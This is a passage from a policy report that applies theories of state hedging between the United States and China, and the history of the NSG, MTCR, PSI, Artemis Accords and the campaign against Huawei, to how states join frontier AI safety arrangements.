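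Haacke found that Malaysia met these tests in the South China Sea dispute. Its leaders avoided calling China a threat, its naval spending was modest, and it bought four ships from China while holding dozens of military activities a year with the United States. Haacke set aside Malaysia's Chinese-backed rail and port projects because the government seemed to have other reasons for them, including its standing at home. Under this demanding rule, a contract with a Chinese company is not evidence of hedging until someone shows why the government signed it.

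Kei Koga (2018), whose work Haacke reviews, compares a state's military, economic and diplomatic policies. Each can lean towards balancing or bandwagoning, and a hedging state mixes the two. A state that leans the same way in all three areas is not hedging, even if its speeches are cautious. Of the eight possible combinations, one is pure balancing and one is pure bandwagoning. The other six are mixtures, which matches Koga's six types of hedging.

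### One invented state, five answers

A hypothetical state has no military alliance and no territorial dispute with either the United States or China. It buys American chips, runs Chinese open-weight models on them, and signs a non-binding statement on frontier AI safety that neither power sponsored.

| Account | Is the state hedging? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goh | Yes, if it split its purchases to avoid having to choose | A promise to buy from one side only |
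| Kuik, three-part test | Not yet: it has spread its ties, but has neither declared itself neutral nor offset its risks | A public refusal to take sides, and limits on both suppliers in sensitive networks |
| Lim and Cooper | No: none of this costs it anything in security | Giving up an American security guarantee to keep its freedom of action |
| Haacke | Unproven: the reasons for its purchases are unknown | Official papers that treat dependence on one supplier as a security risk |
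| Koga | Unclear: its economic ties point both ways and the statement favours neither power | An American-sponsored statement, which would set its diplomacy against its use of Chinese models |

Kuik's older two-policy test would give a different answer from his three-part test, because the state gets cheap models and has more than one supplier. A researcher who counted the hedgers on a list of AI signatories could therefore report almost any number, depending on the definition. Signing the safety statement has very little effect on any of these verdicts. Signing would be more informative if one of the powers opposed the statement, because the state would then have something to lose by signing.

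### Does the concept cover everything?

Most governments want both security and profit from their dealings with great powers, so a definition of hedging that requires only a mixture of policies will include nearly all of them. Haacke calls the middle ground in Kuik's scheme a very large residual category. Jones and Jenne (2021), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, add that researchers overstate how strategic the behaviour is. As Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) summarise their view, hedging is little more than prudent diplomacy. Haacke and Ciorciari also cite research that explains apparent hedging as a compromise between quarrelling government departments.

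To see how much the disagreement matters, Haacke compared studies that classified Southeast Asian states. Those from before 2010 mostly agreed with each other, but later ones did not. One of the later studies, Chen and Yang (2013), counted a state as hedging if it saw China as a serious threat but expected economic benefits from it, or if it saw little threat but expected no benefits.

| State | Chen and Yang | Lim and Cooper | Goh, 2016 | Kuik |
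|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | Moving towards it | Yes |
| Thailand | Yes | No | Uncertain, as an American ally | Yes |
| Laos | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Singapore was the only state that every study counted as a hedger, and even that case is open to question. Haacke notes that Chinese observers tend to see Singapore as siding with Washington. He adds that in 2016 its prime minister described international law and open sea lanes as matters of survival, which sounds more like a response to a threat than to a risk.

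Supporters of the concept have replied in different ways. Haacke, and Lim and Cooper, defined hedging narrowly enough that a state might not qualify. Haacke and Ciorciari accept that the confusion has limited the concept's usefulness, and treat hedging as a form of risk management. A narrow definition, however, excludes most of what governments do about AI, including buying it, training people to use it and signing statements about it.

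In 2008 Kuik described hedging as purposeful. His later work keeps the broader definition but allows that hedging may be an instinctive, "just in case" response from a government with no coherent plan. He also argues that governments avoid the word because announcing a hedge would signal distrust and so create the risk they wanted to avoid. Both points are plausible, but they make his account harder to test, because neither the lack of a plan nor silence about hedging would be evidence that a government isn't hedging.

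Kuik shows that some states fall outside the definition of hedging. He compared defence white papers and related documents from Australia, Malaysia and Vietnam, and concluded that Australia was balancing while the other two were hedging. Australia's documents put the American alliance at the centre of its policy and expressed growing concern about China. Malaysia and Vietnam avoided calling China a threat and rejected alliances. Vietnam's 2019 paper mentioned the South China Sea dispute but ruled out siding with one country against another.

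The contrast is clear, though governments choose their words most carefully in documents like white papers. Kuik also led the team that wrote one of them, Malaysia's, according to the China and the World Program's *Theorizing Hedging* (2026).

### What makes hedging possible, and what ends it

Scholars disagree about how growing rivalry affects hedging. In *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia* (The Asan Forum, 2020), Kuik argued that all-out war would leave small states no room to hedge, but that great uncertainty would make hedging more common. In *When Hedging Fails* (2025), Korolev expects hedging to become harder before all-out war. While the contest between the great powers is undecided, they put less pressure on smaller states. Once they start to balance against each other in earnest, a hedging state needs a protector in case things go wrong, and its leaders have less room for error. Both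 scholars may be right, since more governments could want to hedge while fewer succeed.

Korolev tested this explanation on five cases. He counted hedging as successful if a state lost neither territory nor the ability to act independently.

- Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed. Both suffered serious harm to their sovereignty and eventually turned to balancing against Russia.
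- Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded, although hedging had become harder for them.
- The Philippines succeeded only in part, because it gave up some independence for closer security ties.

Korolev calls the study a series of plausibility probes, meaning that it shows the explanation is worth pursuing but does not prove it. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of his three causes, which are uncertainty about the great powers, access to protection and prudent leadership. The two failures also involved the same neighbour, which was prepared to use force. Prudence is hard to judge fairly once the outcomes are known. For AI, access to protection is probably the most useful of the three, and would mean a second source of chips, models or technical help.

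A strong sense of threat can end hedging, but governments with similar disputes react differently. After China seized Scarborough Shoal in 2012, the Philippines agreed to host large rotating deployments of American forces. Vietnam and Malaysia also had disputes with China in the South China Sea, but in Kuik's analysis they kept hedging, while Australia, which has no claims there, chose to balance against China. Goh found that Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei sought deeper partnerships with China after 2010 because China worried them. A frightening incident with Chinese AI might likewise lead some governments to seek closer contact with Beijing.

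Domestic politics explains some of these differences. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik concludes that international conditions largely explain why states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain which form it takes. Kuik (2024) links Malaysia's hedging to its governing elites' need to justify their rule.

The Philippines fits this division poorly. It leaned on its American alliance under Benigno Aquino, then moved towards light hedging under Rodrigo Duterte, who wanted more economic benefit from China. It has since returned to balancing. China was pressing its claims at sea throughout, so the changes of president seem to explain these policy shifts better than any change in the international system. An AI arrangement that depends on one leader's signature could be just as vulnerable to a change of leader.

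A great power can also try to end hedging by demanding exclusivity. In the example with two suppliers, suppose that dealing with both angers them, so that each is 50 per cent likely to cut the state off, up from 20 per cent. The state then has a 25 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 20 per cent with a single supplier, so hedging no longer works as insurance. Ukraine faced such a demand before 2014. According to a December 2012 press report cited by Korolev, the European Union regarded any Ukrainian part in the Russian-led Customs Union as incompatible with closer integration with Europe.

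A great power may hesitate to make a state choose between blocs if it needs that state. *Better safe than sorry* (2024) examines why great powers accommodate hedging states that are of high value to them. A state with rare minerals or a good testing institute therefore has a better chance of keeping both memberships than one with neither.

States can also decline to respond to the rivalry at all. In *After Hedging* (2023), Kai He and Huiyun Feng list buck-passing, or leaving the problem to others, as an option alongside hedging, balancing and bandwagoning. In their model, policymakers choose among the four based on what they expect to gain or lose from a change in the international order. They apply the model to Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Thailand. Buck-passing resembles free-riding in the climate models, and it may explain some governments' absence from AI safety texts better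 than any calculation about Washington and Beijing.

### Hedging sector by sector

Much of this research assumes that a state has one overall position between two powers. Ikenberry (2015) instead described two hierarchies in East Asia, one for security led by the United States and one for the economy led by China. In *Continental Asia and the Rise of Portfolio Politics*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Murtazashvili (2026) takes this division much further, arguing that governments in the countries that lie between Türkiye and China choose partners sector by sector, much as an investor chooses assets. Uzbekistan, for example, has a Russian contractor for its first nuclear power plant and European finance for reform-linked projects, but allows no foreign military bases.

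Murtazashvili distinguishes hedging, a defensive response to uncertainty about the great powers, from portfolio politics, a lasting strategy in which a government picks the partner that suits each job. Kazakhstan, for example, brought in an American company to develop tungsten because China controls more than 80 per cent of the world's supply. The strategy also survived a crisis in January 2022, when a Russian-led force helped the Kazakh government put down unrest and many observers expected Kazakhstan to move closer to Moscow. Five months later President Tokayev, with Vladimir Putin beside him, refused to recognise the Russian-backed breakaway territories in eastern Ukraine.

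The distinction from hedging is less clear than Murtazashvili suggests. A government that simply picks the best partner for each job doesn't need a backup. Yet Kazakhstan continues to invest in the pipeline through Russia that carries 80 per cent of its crude oil, while sending growing volumes through a second route that avoids Russia. Murtazashvili describes this as finding a second partner for the same job, which is a form of insurance.

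Other specialists still call Kazakhstan a hedger. Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, describes "double-hedging", in which the country leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards Türkiye, Europe, the United States and others to protect itself from both China and Russia. Dos Santos and Borges (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Geoeconomic Hedging*, distinguish hedging from diversification by purpose. A state that trades with several members of one bloc has diversified, but it hedges only if it spreads its ties to preserve its independence. They look for three kinds of behaviour: seeking investment from competing powers, joining multilateral institutions to dilute pressure from any one power, and preventing a single outsider from controlling vital infrastructure.

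Kazakhstan received $25.8 billion under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2025, the most in any year since the programme began. By itself, that could be a sign of growing dependence on China. The argument that Kazakhstan is hedging rests on its other ties, including those with the European Union, which Kassenova identifies as its largest trading and investment partner.

Kukeyeva (2025), in *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, proposes indicators that researchers could track over time, including how concentrated a country's trade, finance and transport routes are, how many institutions it takes part in and how deeply, and how much spare capacity its alternative routes have. Kukeyeva also separates hedging for insurance from hedging for influence, in which a state joins institutions to help shape their rules. This distinction is useful for AI safety groups because a state with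 no frontier developer has little to insure through a testing network but may want a say in the tests.

Most of this evidence comes from pipelines, railways and minerals, but a little concerns technology. Kassenova finds that Kazakhstan is working with both China and the United States on digital services. China is willing and able to be its main partner, but worries about depending on Chinese technology push Kazakhstan towards the United States. Kazakhstan has some freedom to work with both at this early stage, but could lose it if the two powers continue to separate their technologies. Kuik has also applied his framework to technology, presenting Southeast Asian responses to the US–China contest as trade-offs between economic gain and security.

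AI may be harder to divide between rival powers by sector than the rest of an economy, because models run on chips, and a country that supplies the chips can set conditions on whose models run on them. An American tungsten venture, by contrast, doesn't affect a Chinese railway. If a chip supplier does set such conditions, a state could no longer get chips from one power and models from another, and would again have to choose between them.

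### Do small states and middle powers differ?

Much of the literature treats states caught between rival blocs as one group. *Better safe than sorry* calls them all secondary states, and Korolev writes about smaller powers. Kuik distinguishes "middle states" from middle powers. Middle states are caught between competing powers, whatever their size. Middle powers are the middle states that can launch an initiative, work with others to turn it into regular cooperation, and make that cooperation matter. Finland would qualify as a middle power if its call for control of frontier AI leads to a working institution.

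Kukeyeva expects middle powers to be especially inclined to hedge, because rules and institutions give them influence they lack militarily. Goh's early work suggests that bargaining power matters more than size. She wrote that some states, such as Vietnam and Cambodia, hedge because they must, while others, such as Thailand and to some extent Singapore, hedge because they can. Vietnam has far more people than Singapore, but in the mid-2000s it had fewer options. If so, a small state with something both powers want can hedge like a middle power, while a larger one that depends on a single supplier may be unable to. None of the comparisons above measured bargaining power separately from size, so this remains a reasonable guess.

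### What each account predicts for an AI safety group

These scholars wrote mostly about armies, trade and infrastructure, so applying their ideas to AI safety takes some extrapolation. Their ideas still lead to expectations that readers can check against the record since 2023 and against later events.

- Goh: states allied with neither power should prefer safety groups that include both the United States and China, or neither. If many such states joined a group led by one power, and made no comparable commitment to the other, her account would fit badly.
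- Kuik: a state that joins a safety group close to one power should soon make an offsetting move towards the other, such as a research agreement or a purchase of models. If most new members did nothing of the kind within about two years, that would count against him.
- Lim and Cooper: a signature on a non-binding safety statement should reveal almost nothing about alignment. Allies and non-allies should divide only when membership has a security cost, such as sharing sensitive test results or excluding a supplier. If alliances predicted who signs cheap statements just as well, this account would be wrong.
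- Haacke: governments that describe foreign AI as a risk should keep their future alignment unclear, while those that describe one power's AI as a present threat should take sides. The evidence against him would be governments that named such a threat in official papers and went on sending mixed signals.
- Koga: some states should use AI groups to offset their ties in other areas, as when a buyer of American weapons joins a Chinese-led AI body. If AI memberships simply followed military ties, they would not be part of any such mixture.
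- Korolev: as rivalry hardens, the states with no alternative supplier or protector should be the first to give up one side's groups. If they kept both memberships while better-protected states left, his explanation would not hold for AI.
- Murtazashvili: governments should join according to what each group does, so membership of a supply-chain grouping should say little about whether a state joins a safety arrangement. A strong link between the two, in either direction, would suggest that states are choosing camps after all.
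- Jones and Jenne: there may be no strategy to find. Governments may sign whatever they receive an invitation to and have the staff to handle, in which case a list of invitations and ministry budgets would predict membership as well as any theory of hedging.

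## How did states respond to earlier small groups controlling dual-use technology?

The first AI safety arrangements date from 2023, so it is too early to know how reluctant governments will eventually respond to them. Older controls on dual-use technology go back as far as 1975. Some states targeted by those controls later applied to join the groups that ran them, and India gained many of the benefits of one group without becoming a member.

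### The nuclear and missile suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters were competing hard to sell reactors at the time. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised a secret diplomatic effort to agree on criteria for keeping sensitive exports out of weapons programmes. This effort led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which began in 1975. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* lists the seven founders as Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain and the main Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union.

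The NSG has no treaty. Its members adopt guidelines, and each government applies them when it decides whether to license an export. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that a buyer must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1992 the normal requirement has been "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in the buyer's country, not only what it imports. This also benefited the exporters, because a competitor could no longer win a contract by demanding less of the buyer.

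The United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, this time without the Soviet Union. Members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Space rockets use much of the same technology, so the rule also restricted countries that wanted to launch satellites.

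Non-aligned governments objected to both groups. Critics called them cartels because the countries that sold the technology decided among themselves who could buy it. The critics also had a legal argument about nuclear exports. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy, and they had not agreed to extra conditions that the suppliers drew up in private.

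The groups still kept growing. The NSG had been inactive for years before 1991, but by June 1993 it had 29 members and was considering applications from Argentina and South Africa, according to a British Foreign Office file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). Both countries had run secretive nuclear programmes that the suppliers had tried to hold back. Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* now lists them among the group's 48 members, along with Brazil and China. For a government that had given up a weapons programme, membership was a public sign that others now trusted it as a supplier. It also gave that government a veto, because the group decides by consensus.

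#### India, from target to member

India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency for buying rocket-engine technology from Russia, a sale which it said violated the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

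The United States then changed its policy, largely because it wanted India as a partner in Asia. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade, and in September 2008 the NSG exempted it from the full-scope rule. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme, to open the civilian ones to inspectors and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that pressed for stricter terms before agreeing.

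Full membership was harder to obtain. India became the 35th member of the MTCR on 27 June 2016. The MTCR's *Chairs' statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016) describes the consensus decision to admit it as the result of years of discussion. Three days earlier, India's bid to join the NSG had failed because of stiff opposition from China and a few other countries, according to Rediff's *India joins Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016). China belonged to the NSG but not to the MTCR, so it could block India only in the NSG.

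China's stated reason for opposing India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was that India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NSG considers whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but it has not always required this. France was outside the NPT when it helped found the group, and Argentina had not signed the treaty when it applied to join. China also wanted the same criteria for every applicant outside the NPT, which would have included its partner Pakistan. India is still not one of the group's 48 members.

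The 2008 waiver had already made membership less valuable to India by letting it buy reactors and uranium from abroad, though India still had no say in future rules. The members had given up their best inducement in return for promises that left India's weapons programme in place. A safety group that gives a valued outsider full access to its models would weaken its own bargaining position in the same way.

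### Intercepting weapons shipments

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. They had to let it go because no law allowed them to seize the cargo. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* cites this failure as one reason the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) the following year. The other ten founders were Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain.

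A state joins by publicly endorsing a short Statement of Interdiction Principles. A State Department release carried by Publicnow (2024) describes the commitment as voluntary and political. Governments promise to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods, within their own laws and international law. In return, their officials take part in exercises and work out with others which interceptions would be legal.

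Those terms attracted many states. Bangkok Post's *Asean must take anti-WMD pact seriously* counted 102 participants shortly before Malaysia became the 103rd.

Malaysia stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative for more than a decade, although it had good reason to worry about smuggling. In 2003 inspectors found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and Malaysia later passed its own export-control law. Prime Minister Najib Razak announced Malaysia's endorsement of the initiative beside President Barack Obama on 27 April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Malaysia Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2014). (Some chronologies give 29 April, the date of the State Department's note.) Obama was the first American president to visit Malaysia in almost 50 years.

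Lockman (2014), in *International security takes a surge forward*, admitted that Malaysia could have gone on meeting its responsibilities from outside the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), as it always had. But he thought joining would make it better able to meet them and signal that it took the problem seriously. According to the Bangkok Post article, however, Southeast Asian governments endorsed the PSI mainly as a concession to the United States. They saw less of a threat from weapons of mass destruction than Washington did and had more pressing concerns.

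The timing supports the second explanation, though both could be true. Thailand had also endorsed the PSI around the time of a visit by Obama, in November 2012. In an analysis, Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, observed that American efforts to persuade the rest of the region had looked suspect while Thailand, a treaty ally, remained outside. It also warned that making declarations was easier than implementing them, particularly if officials regarded the subject as an American agenda. Vietnam followed on 20 May 2014, less than three weeks after a Chinese oil rig arrived in waters Vietnam claims. The dispute may have made the decision easier, but Vietnamese officials had probably begun preparing it earlier.

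Indonesia, which faces Malaysia across the Strait of Malacca, reached the opposite conclusion and in 2006 turned down an American request to join the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its officials objected that a few countries had drawn up the principles without a multilateral negotiation, and that intercepting ships could infringe Indonesia's sovereignty and conflict with the law of the sea. Indonesia had more at stake in how ships were intercepted than most countries because foreign ships cross the archipelago every day.

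China said it shared the aim of stopping proliferation but doubted that the interceptions were legal. India also had legal doubts, and disliked the idea of endorsing rules that an inner group had written. All three are absent from the initiative's *Endorsing States List*, which does include Belarus and Kazakhstan.

Distance from Washington doesn't easily explain India's refusal, because India was negotiating its nuclear deal with the United States in the same years. It accepted an arrangement that gave it reactors and declined one that would mostly have required it to cooperate at sea. This fits some researchers' expectation that governments choose partners sector by sector. Malaysia was passing controls of its own during its long period outside, so counting signatures can also mislead.

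### Two groups for the Moon

The Artemis Accords set out principles for civilian activity in space, such as transparency, emergency assistance and the release of scientific data. They also support the extraction of lunar resources, on which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is unclear. The United States drew them up with Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, and the eight governments signed on 13 October 2020. As SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) explains, any government may join, even one without a space programme.

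China and Russia announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), in June 2021. It is only partly a rival to the Accords, because it is a plan to build a station and they are a code of conduct. Secure World Foundation, an American group that tracks both, counts 13 states in the ILRS and notes that its principles are not public. China's space agency counted 17 in TV BRICS's *New countries join international lunar station project*, but that included international organisations.

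Three states belong to both:

| State | Joined the ILRS | Signed the Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Senegal | 2024 | July 2025 |
| Serbia | 2024 | July 2026 |

Payload's *ILRS Member Thailand Poised to Join Artemis Accords* reports that Thailand's science minister expected the Accords to help the country's space industry compete internationally. The head of Senegal's space agency called space "a tool of development". When Serbia joined the ILRS, Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation told SpaceNews that the country was reaffirming its connection to Russia while getting more tangible benefits from China. The Serbian government's *Serbia joins Artemis space programme* reports that its foreign minister later justified signing the US-led Accords by saying they rest on the 1967 treaty. He signed the day before the first strategic dialogue between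 Serbia and the United States.

Neither side appears to have punished any of the three. American officials had made clear they were not asking countries to choose, according to Payload's *ILRS Member Senegal Joins Artemis Accords*. In 2026 NASA invited every signatory of the Accords to help develop its Moon Base.

China's conduct towards Thailand is better evidence than any such statement, because China could have withheld a place on its Chang'e-7 spacecraft. Thai scientists had built an instrument for the spacecraft to measure cosmic rays, and they handed it over on 29 August 2025, eight months after Thailand signed the Accords, according to the Thai outlet MGR Online's *ครั้งแรกของไทย!*. The Nation's *Thailand's lunar payload CE-7 MATCH set for Chang'e 7 mission* (2026) reports that the instrument was still on the mission a year later. China then postponed the launch beyond 2026, but CBS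 News' *China postpones Chang'e-7 moon launch as mission fails to meet launch conditions* links the delay to the mission as a whole, not to Thailand.

All three states joined the Chinese-led project first, so it is not yet known how Washington would react if an Artemis signatory later joined that project. An earlier case suggests that export rules might cause trouble. The United Arab Emirates, a founder of the Accords, planned to send a small rover to the Moon on the same Chinese mission. According to press reports in 2023, American export rules on components stopped the plan. A state can belong to both groups and still be barred from flying one power's parts on the other's spacecraft.

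The Accords had 76 signatories by late September 2026, according to NASA (2026), and Vietnam became the 78th in October. So many states could join because most have no plans to land anything on the Moon and would give up nothing there by following the rules.

### The campaign against Huawei

American officials asked for much more in their campaign against Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. From about 2018 they pressed other governments to keep its equipment out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that China could use it for spying. Australia was one of the first to ban it, in August 2018. In 2020 the State Department began to gather like-minded governments and companies under the name "Clean Network", but American officials mainly pressed governments one at a time.

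Britain at first resisted American pressure to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 it barred the company from the core of the networks but let it supply up to 35 per cent of the rest. In May the United States cut off Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. In July the government banned new purchases from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It expected its decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and to cost up to £2 billion. American warnings had not persuaded Britain, but the chip controls changed its technical assessment by making Huawei's equipment less dependable.

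Germany hedged between the United States and China. The American ambassador warned in 2019 that using Huawei could limit intelligence sharing, and the Chinese ambassador hinted at consequences for German carmakers. A 2021 law let the government ban risky components but named no company. It took until July 2024 for ministers and operators to agree to remove Chinese components from core networks by the end of 2026, with a 2029 deadline for the software that manages the antennas. By moving slowly, Germany avoided an open break with either country, but its operators kept installing equipment they would later have to replace.

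Hungary resisted American pressure over Huawei. In February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in Budapest that the presence of Huawei equipment would make it harder for the United States to work alongside a partner. That November, Hungary's foreign minister opened the way for Huawei to help build the country's 5G network, according to a Reuters report cited by ChannelE2E. Hungary remained in NATO with the same American guarantee as other members. The United States would have found it difficult to carry out its threat, because reducing military cooperation would have hurt the alliance as well as Hungary.

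In a study of many more countries, Jakobsen, Christie and Jakobsen found that states relying on American security guarantees were far more likely to reject Huawei, while less powerful states tended to accept it. Trade with China seemed to influence decisions, but trade with the United States did not. They conclude that states behaved like clients following a patron. Hungary is an exception. Britain fits the pattern, but its sequence of decisions shows that an alliance alone did not determine the outcome.

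Practical problems also held governments back. Oxford Information Labs pointed out that an outright ban might be impossible for countries with Huawei equipment already in their networks, and that Washington had confused its security argument by mixing it with trade disputes. Tirkey warned in *The 5G Dilemma* that two separate sets of networks might not work together, which would raise costs for everyone. Governments now choosing AI suppliers will find it cheaper to exclude one before their hospitals and tax systems depend on its models.

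### What drew in the late joiners

| Arrangement | Size at start and later | Exclusive? | What membership offered | Could others see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | 7 in 1975; 48 now | No, Cold War rivals both belonged | A veto and standing as a trusted supplier | Partly: inspectors visit buyers, but licensing decisions are mostly private |
| MTCR | 7 in 1987; 35 by June 2016 | No rival group, but China stayed outside | A veto and easier access to technology | Partly: others can see missile tests but not most sales of parts |
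| PSI | 11 in 2003; 103 by April 2014 | No | Training, and goodwill in Washington | Poorly: governments keep many interceptions secret |
| Artemis Accords | 8 in 2020; 78 by October 2026 | No | A chance to work with NASA | Hardly tested, as few members operate on the Moon |
| Huawei campaign | No fixed membership | Yes, against one country's suppliers | Smoother security ties with the United States | Well: operators know whose equipment they have bought |

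The Huawei campaign was the only one of these that required exclusivity, and it split America's allies. It also imposed the highest direct costs on most of the states that complied, so exclusivity may not be the only reason the allies split. The United States and China were also competing in the Artemis case, but the Artemis Accords had no exclusivity condition. A quarter of the states in the Chinese-led project, not counting China and Russia, also signed the accords.

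Late joiners to the NSG and the MTCR mainly wanted benefits that came from the group itself. Argentina and South Africa wanted recognition as responsible suppliers, and India wanted a say over rules that had been used against it. In the PSI and the Accords, governments often seem to have joined to gain goodwill from the sponsor. Malaysia and Serbia joined around the time of high-level meetings with American officials. A state that joins for this reason may do little afterwards, and it has less reason to stay if relations with the sponsor worsen.

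States did not always agree, even when everyone could see whether they complied. Hungary chose Huawei even though its choice was visible to everyone. Visibility mattered more when members were competitors. For example, a reactor exporter could more easily give up a sale if it knew that the buyer would face inspections whichever supplier it used.

States that objected to being excluded did not all stay out for good. Argentina and Brazil at first resisted nuclear controls but later helped run them. Indonesia has never endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which it opposed because of concerns about its own waters as well as who had written the rules. Founders can address a complaint about exclusion by offering the state a seat, but they would have to change the rules to address a concern like Indonesia's about its waters.

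### How far the comparison with AI holds

The AI arrangements most similar to the old supplier groups deal with supply chains. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing the leakage of sensitive technological knowledge as a central aim of the San Francisco Declaration. Advanced chips are fairly well suited to this kind of control because few companies can make them and they have to cross borders, where customs officers can hold them. Smugglers get some through, as they did with centrifuge parts, but each shipment gives officials a chance to catch them.

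A company can sell access to an AI model abroad without shipping anything, and can end that access within minutes. Nuclear suppliers never had that power. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada could stop helping, but it could not take back the reactor it had supplied. An AI group whose members host the best models could therefore threaten to withdraw its benefits far more credibly than the Nuclear Suppliers Group could. Other governments know this, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier. The power to cut off access also usually lies directly with a company and only indirectly with its government.

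A supplier loses control over a model once somebody has copied its trained parameters. Nuclear technology also leaked when Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs to several countries, but his customers still needed precision parts and uranium, so seizing one ship could set a programme back. Someone with a stolen or openly published model needs only enough computing power to run it, which for many models is easy to rent. A copy is also nearly impossible to intercept in transit because it looks like any other encrypted data.

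Both the NSG and the MTCR cover technical information as well as equipment, so a government may require a licence before an engineer emails a design abroad. Such rules depend heavily on exporters policing themselves. They might work for a few AI companies with good security and a strong interest in keeping their models private, but they would not stop a developer that wants to give its model away.

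Another difference is that the nuclear suppliers restricted what other countries could buy and left their own programmes alone, whereas governments in a safety arrangement restrain their own developers. This places a greater burden on the leading states and gives outsiders less to resent. The cartel complaint would return if a group decided that some models were too dangerous to sell to everyone and kept them for its members. If the group refused a ministry access to a model that finds security flaws, while the ministry's rivals used it to repair their own networks, the ministry could not easily tell whether the motive was caution or commercial advantage.

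The slow pace of earlier groups may be the hardest part of their record for an AI group to repeat. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 17 years to make full-scope safeguards a general condition of supply, and a year later it still had only 29 members. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough during that time that the group's rules still covered the right equipment when latecomers joined. An AI group that took as long would be controlling models that anyone could run at home.

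## Which states have joined frontier AI safety arrangements, and what did they commit to?

The United States and China both signed the first arrangement on frontier AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but they have not both signed a text devoted to the subject since. Britain had invited them to a summit at Bletchley Park, along with other governments including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. The signatories agreed that AI posed significant risks, from deliberate misuse or from systems that escape human control, and promised to build policies around those risks, according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The series of summits was also meant to strengthen the science of these risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and to give companies a place to present their safety plans, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

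At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in Paris. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign. Transformer obtained a draft of the Paris statement shortly before that summit, in February 2025, and found that it built on none of the commitments from Bletchley or Seoul.

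The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris communique, but for different reasons. Vice-President Vance complained of too much regulation and warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". The British government objected that the text offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. A spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. The denial is weak evidence, since governments seldom admit to following an ally, but Britain's stated concern about national security fits its decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

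China, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Singapore signed the Paris AI Action Summit statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Australia also signed, and its government used the summit to continue the earlier safety work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the country's part in a working group on the institutions set up after the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

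The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories in February 2026, when 88 countries and international organisations, including China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It mainly covered access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. On safety, it kept a general sentence about secure, trustworthy and robust AI, and a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. It dropped Seoul's thresholds and Bletchley's concern about losing control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, a position consistent with endorsing the declaration because it imposed no binding rules.

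### The network of testing institutes

As the summits moved away from safety, officials and researchers continued the technical work through the network that ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form in Seoul. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul document, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, did not join as separate members.

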